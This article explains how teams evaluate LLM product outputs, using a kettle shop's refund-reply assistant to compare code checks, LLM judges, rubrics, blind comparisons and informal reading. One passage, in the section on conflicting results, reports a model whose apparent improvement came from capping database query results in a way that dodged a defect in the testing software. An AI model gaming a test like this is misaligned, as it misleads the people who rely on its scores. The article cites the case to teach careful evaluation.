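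Of the respondents, 54.4% had combined subjective and mechanical measures. One team whose product writes concluding slides counted the bullet points and measured sentence length, then separately assessed whether the content was grounded in the source. Hardly anyone who tried such a combination found it useless. But the survey counted "somewhat useful" as satisfaction, and fewer than 3% of the people whom Nahar and colleagues emailed had replied.

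*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent figures. Of 31 practitioners whose agents were in use or on trial, 74% had people check outputs, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used fixed rules. In 15 of 20 case studies, the team had no set of test tasks with expected outputs. Every case-study team with an LLM judge also used human reviewers. The judge gave a confidence score with each verdict, and experts read the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the others.

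All three studies rely on volunteers' accounts of their own work, so they are better evidence of what teams do than of whether those practices are effective.

### Results that lead nowhere

Seventeen of the 19 practitioners had trouble turning results into improvements, a problem Van der Maden and colleagues call the "results-actionability gap". In one case, a tester found a chatbot patronising, and its developers couldn't tell whether to change its tone, its persona, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation. Numbers were no easier to act on. When one practitioner asked what the team would do about a groundedness score of 0.5, the best answer was "we'll monitor for trends".

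A specific criterion solves part of this problem. "Six of twenty replies don't say how to return the item" is much more useful than "4.6 out of ten", but the shop still has to find the cause. The assistant may never have received the return instructions, or it may have dropped them to stay under 100 words.

*An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product* recommends treating each possible cause as a hypothesis and deciding beforehand which result would confirm or rule it out. The shop could paste the return instructions into the assistant's prompt for the six failed requests. If the instructions then appear in the replies, the software hadn't been supplying them. If they are still missing, the shop can restore the original prompt and try lifting the word limit. Van der Maden and colleagues likewise advise changing one thing at a time and recording the date and effect of each change.

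They also suggest that, before launch, a team write down how each component is most likely to fail, how the team would notice and what it could change in response. Their advice draws on the teams that seemed to be coping best, and nobody has tested it. But it takes little effort to follow, and it exposes measures that nobody would act on. If the shop can't name anything it would do about a low score, the manager shouldn't spend time collecting it.

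### Which grader does which job

Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, using LLM judges where code won't work, and using people mainly to check the judges. It also suggests using a separate judge for each quality and letting judges answer "Unknown" instead of guessing.

Descript, one of two customers Anthropic gives as examples, makes video-editing software with an AI agent. Its tests cover three things: "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well". People graded the results at first. Now LLM judges grade them using criteria the product team wrote, and people check the judges from time to time. One set of tests measures quality, and another confirms that the agent can still do what it used to. According to the summary of a talk by two Descript employees, Anthropic's *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (2026), Descript replays real users' projects whenever it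 changes models and has results on quality, cost and speed in under six hours.

Bolt started building its evaluation system later, when many people were already using its agent, and took three months to build it. Software analyses the code the agent writes, other agents test the finished apps in a browser, and LLM judges assess qualities such as whether the agent followed instructions.

A smaller evaluation can follow the same principle. In *Building an internal agent*, code checks whether a conversation received a tag such as "login-successful", and an LLM judge decides whether the response was friendly. Both checks run automatically on every proposed change to the software.

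These are success stories, and two come from a company that sells models to the customers it describes. Still, the teams divided the work in much the same way for quite different products.

### Grading by the person who did the work

People's time is the scarcest resource in all these arrangements. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a post from May 2026, proposes a way to use less of it on software tasks that are hard to grade. Before starting a task, an engineer saves a copy of the project and notes roughly what she intends to do. After she finishes, an AI model turns her notes into full instructions and writes conditions for an LLM judge, and she checks them. An agent then attempts the task from the saved copy.

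The engineer can grade the attempt quickly because she has just solved the same problem. She might ask whether she could have used the agent's work in place of her own. The post estimates that grading would take less than 5% of the time she spent on the task, so 20 gradings would take about as long as doing the task once. If her verdicts match the judge's, the judge can grade later attempts alone. If they don't, she can correct the judge's conditions while she still remembers the work well.

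The kettle shop could try this by having the manager answer a customer's email before she sees the assistant's draft, but the saving would be smaller. If she takes four minutes to write a reply, 5% of that is 12 seconds, and she would need about half a minute just to read a 100-word draft. She might also mark down a good draft because it differs from hers. The method is better suited to work that takes hours. The post gives no results yet.

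### A table for choosing

The costs in this table follow Commey's rough estimates for a thousand outputs, and they leave out the work of setting up each method.

| Form | What it needs | What it captures | What it misses | Cost per output | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten expert verdict | An expert with time to read | Faults that nobody predicted | The reasons, unless she writes them down | Over $1 | She reverses her verdict when she sees the same reply again |
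| Blind comparison | Two versions and several experts | Overall preference, including qualities that are hard to name | Whether either output is good enough | Over $1 per pair | Experts agree no more often than chance, or the longer output keeps winning |
| Examples | Outputs with agreed grades and reasons | Tone and other qualities that are hard to define | Good outputs that look unlike the examples | 1 to 5 cents with an LLM judge | Scores rise as outputs copy an example's length or phrasing |
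| Rubric | Criteria that someone has tried on real outputs | Specific faults that a team can count and fix | Anything that isn't on the list | 1 to 5 cents with an LLM judge | Experts reject outputs that score well |
| Automated metric | A quality that code can measure | Numbers, records and length | Meaning | About a thousandth of a cent | The score improves but customers behave as before |

Few teams will need every row. A shop with one version of its assistant and no plans to change it has little to compare, and a program that only issues refunds and writes no text may need only code-based checks.

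### The refund evaluation from start to finish

The kettle shop drafts 500 replies a day and wants to send most of them without human review. Each draft goes through three stages, starting with the one that uses the fewest resources.

**Code checks the facts.** The software looks up the order and lists every number of days that a correct reply could contain. For the customer with the kettle, these are 30 (the refund limit), 24 (the days since she bought it), 6 (the days she has left) and 5 to 7 (the days the payment takes). A draft fails if it mentions any other number of days, if it has more than 100 words, or if the shop's records show anything other than one £35 refund. Reply B fails because of its 60-day limit and reply C because of its length. But a draft can still pass if it uses a listed number in the wrong place, such as "your money will arrive in 30 days".

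**An LLM judge applies the gate.** The judge has the refund policy in its prompt. It checks whether everything in the reply agrees with the policy and, if the shop wants the item back, whether the reply explains how to return it. Return instructions belong in the gate because the manager refused to send six replies solely for lacking them, even though they were worth only two points in the shop's weighted rubric. Reply A fails the gate, which leaves only reply D.

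**The judge then applies a short rubric.** It has three questions:

1. Is the reply at least as friendly as this example? (The prompt also includes a reply that just misses.)
2. Does the reply answer everything the customer asked?
3. Is there any other reason not to send it?

The rubric needs no weights, because a bad answer to any question sends the draft to the manager, as does an "Unknown".

At 1 to 5 cents a draft, the judge costs $5 to $25 a day, or several times that if a separate judge answers each question. The manager's time is a bigger concern. Suppose 20% of the 500 drafts are bad and the checks together do as well as the judge did in the earlier test, catching 70% of bad replies and wrongly failing 10% of good ones. She has to read 70 bad drafts and 40 good ones, which takes nearly two hours at a minute each. The other 30 bad replies still reach customers.

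If the assistant improves until only 5% of drafts are bad, the checks will stop about 65 drafts a day, and nearly three-quarters of those will be fine. The shop may then gain more by reducing false alarms than by catching a few more bad replies. She still grades her 25 random replies a week.

**Once a month, experts compare versions.** Two or three managers repeat the blind comparison on 50 emails, choosing between replies from the current assistant and a proposed new version. They also say whether they would send each reply they choose. If there is no new version that month, they can compare the assistant's latest replies with its saved replies to the same emails, in case the hosting company has changed the model.

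Fifty emails are enough to detect only a large difference. If the new version wins 30 of the 50 comparisons, its win rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the new version may be no better than the old one. Winning 35 would be fairly convincing evidence that it is better.

### When the parts disagree

The shop should decide what to do about conflicting results before it has any, or people will tend to believe whichever result they were hoping for. It could adopt these rules:

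- If a check fails a draft that the manager likes, she can send the draft by hand after comparing it with the policy and the order. If the check was wrong, someone corrects it instead of learning to ignore it.
- If the judge passes a reply that she rejects, her verdict stands and she looks for the cause.
- If the new version passes more checks but doesn't win the blind comparison, the shop keeps the old version until someone has read the replies on which the two results conflict.
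- If the managers prefer the new version but more customers have to write again, the shop goes by the customers, since they know whether they understood the reply.

The third rule matters because a higher score can come from a fault in the test. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an Anthropic employee, Buleandra, who was about to report that a new model had improved substantially. He read the transcripts and found that the model tended to cap the number of results in its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the testing software. After he fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared.

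An example from van der Maden and colleagues supports the fourth rule. A practitioner who builds voice systems for cars watched people think aloud as they tried one. When the system did something only roughly related to the request, the technical staff would call it a bug, but the user would be delighted and think it had done exactly what they wanted. The rule shouldn't extend to facts, though, because a customer who is happy with a 60-day refund limit is still wrong about it.

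### What to build first

Reading outputs takes the least effort of any useful evaluation. *AI Evals* recommends that one expert spend 30 minutes on 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change. Many of the faults the expert finds will be ordinary bugs that the team can fix immediately, without building a test for them. If code can detect a fault, an automated check takes so little work that it is probably worth adding.

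An LLM judge takes more work. *AI Evals* suggests 100 to 200 labelled examples for each kind of failure, so the shop's two gate questions would need 200 to 400, which would take the manager roughly three to seven hours to label. That is reasonable for a fault that recurs after the developers have tried to fix it, but not for one that appeared once in March.

OpenAI recommends a similar order for testing image models, starting with strict correctness checks and grading quality only after the failures are under control. The kettle shop should therefore get the refund limit right before it tries to distinguish a 3 from a 4 for friendliness. The blind comparison needs no labels, so the shop can run one as soon as it has two versions.

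Cost also determines how often to run each part. *Your AI Product Needs Evals* describes running simple tests on every code change, model and human evaluations on a regular schedule, and experiments on real customers, which are the most expensive, only for significant product changes.

Some teams can stop after the first step. If the shop received only 15 refund requests a day, the manager could read every draft in a quarter of an hour. Labelling 200 replies for a judge would take about two weeks of emails, and the judge would save her only a few minutes a day. One practitioner interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues said that an evaluation should be "proportional to what is at stake". The manager would already be limiting the harm by reading every reply before it goes out.

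Informal checking is no longer enough when a team can't tell whether a change has helped. According to Anthropic, this often happens when users complain that an agent has got worse and the team can only guess whether they are right. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 test tasks based on real failures, which are enough at first because early changes tend to have large effects.

### Should teams always become more formal?

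Anthropic makes a good practical case for formal tests. It says that when a better model comes out, a team with tests can switch within days, while one without them faces weeks of checking by hand. In its advertisement for an online session, *Evals for AI Agents* (2026), Anthropic also says that most teams with AI agents can't tell whether a new model improves their product. It gives no figures, but the claim fits what practitioners told van der Maden and colleagues.

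Van der Maden and colleagues nevertheless defend vibe checks, arguing that manual testing may be a necessary response to how LLMs behave. The same prompt can produce different outputs, users can reasonably disagree about which is better, and a familiar metric such as accuracy may not show what to change. One practitioner called informal checks "irreplaceable". Earlier researchers, including Nahar and colleagues, had treated manual testing as a burden or as a stopgap until better metrics arrived.

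People may keep using a method only because they lack the time or training for anything else, so its continued use doesn't show that it's necessary. Several practitioners wanted more structure, and one described the current approach as "not at all scientific". The developers of the "patronising" chatbot also found that informal impressions can be as hard to act on as scores.

A better argument for continuing to check informally is that formal tests limit what a team looks at. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* points out that benchmarks have to run quickly and automatically, which restricts them to tidy tasks with clear answers. It proposes giving up some rigour to try AI on people's actual work. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues also test AI on real tasks, and one result was an early warning that AI could fill app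 stores with spam.

Product evaluations can be too narrow in the same way. Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests allowed only one attempt at each coding task and missed the model's improvement on longer, more complex work. A new set of formal tests helped, but Qodo built it only after someone had realised that the old scores were misleading.

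Teams shouldn't always give up informal methods when they adopt formal ones. Anthropic first relied on feedback from employees and users to evaluate its coding agent, Claude Code. It later added tests for narrow qualities, such as concision, and then for broader ones, such as whether the agent writes needlessly complicated code. It still studies users and monitors the product.

Informal checks can also become more repeatable without turning into metrics. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how people try out LLMs for themselves, found that people differ both in what they ask and in how they judge the answers. The support manager could record both by keeping five awkward emails to try on every new version, with a note of what she looks for in each reply. A colleague could then repeat the check.

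Sometimes a formal check should become informal again. If the friendliness question keeps stopping replies that the manager then sends unchanged, the shop should remove the question until she has better examples to give the judge. In the meantime, she can go back to reading replies for tone and noting what bothers her.
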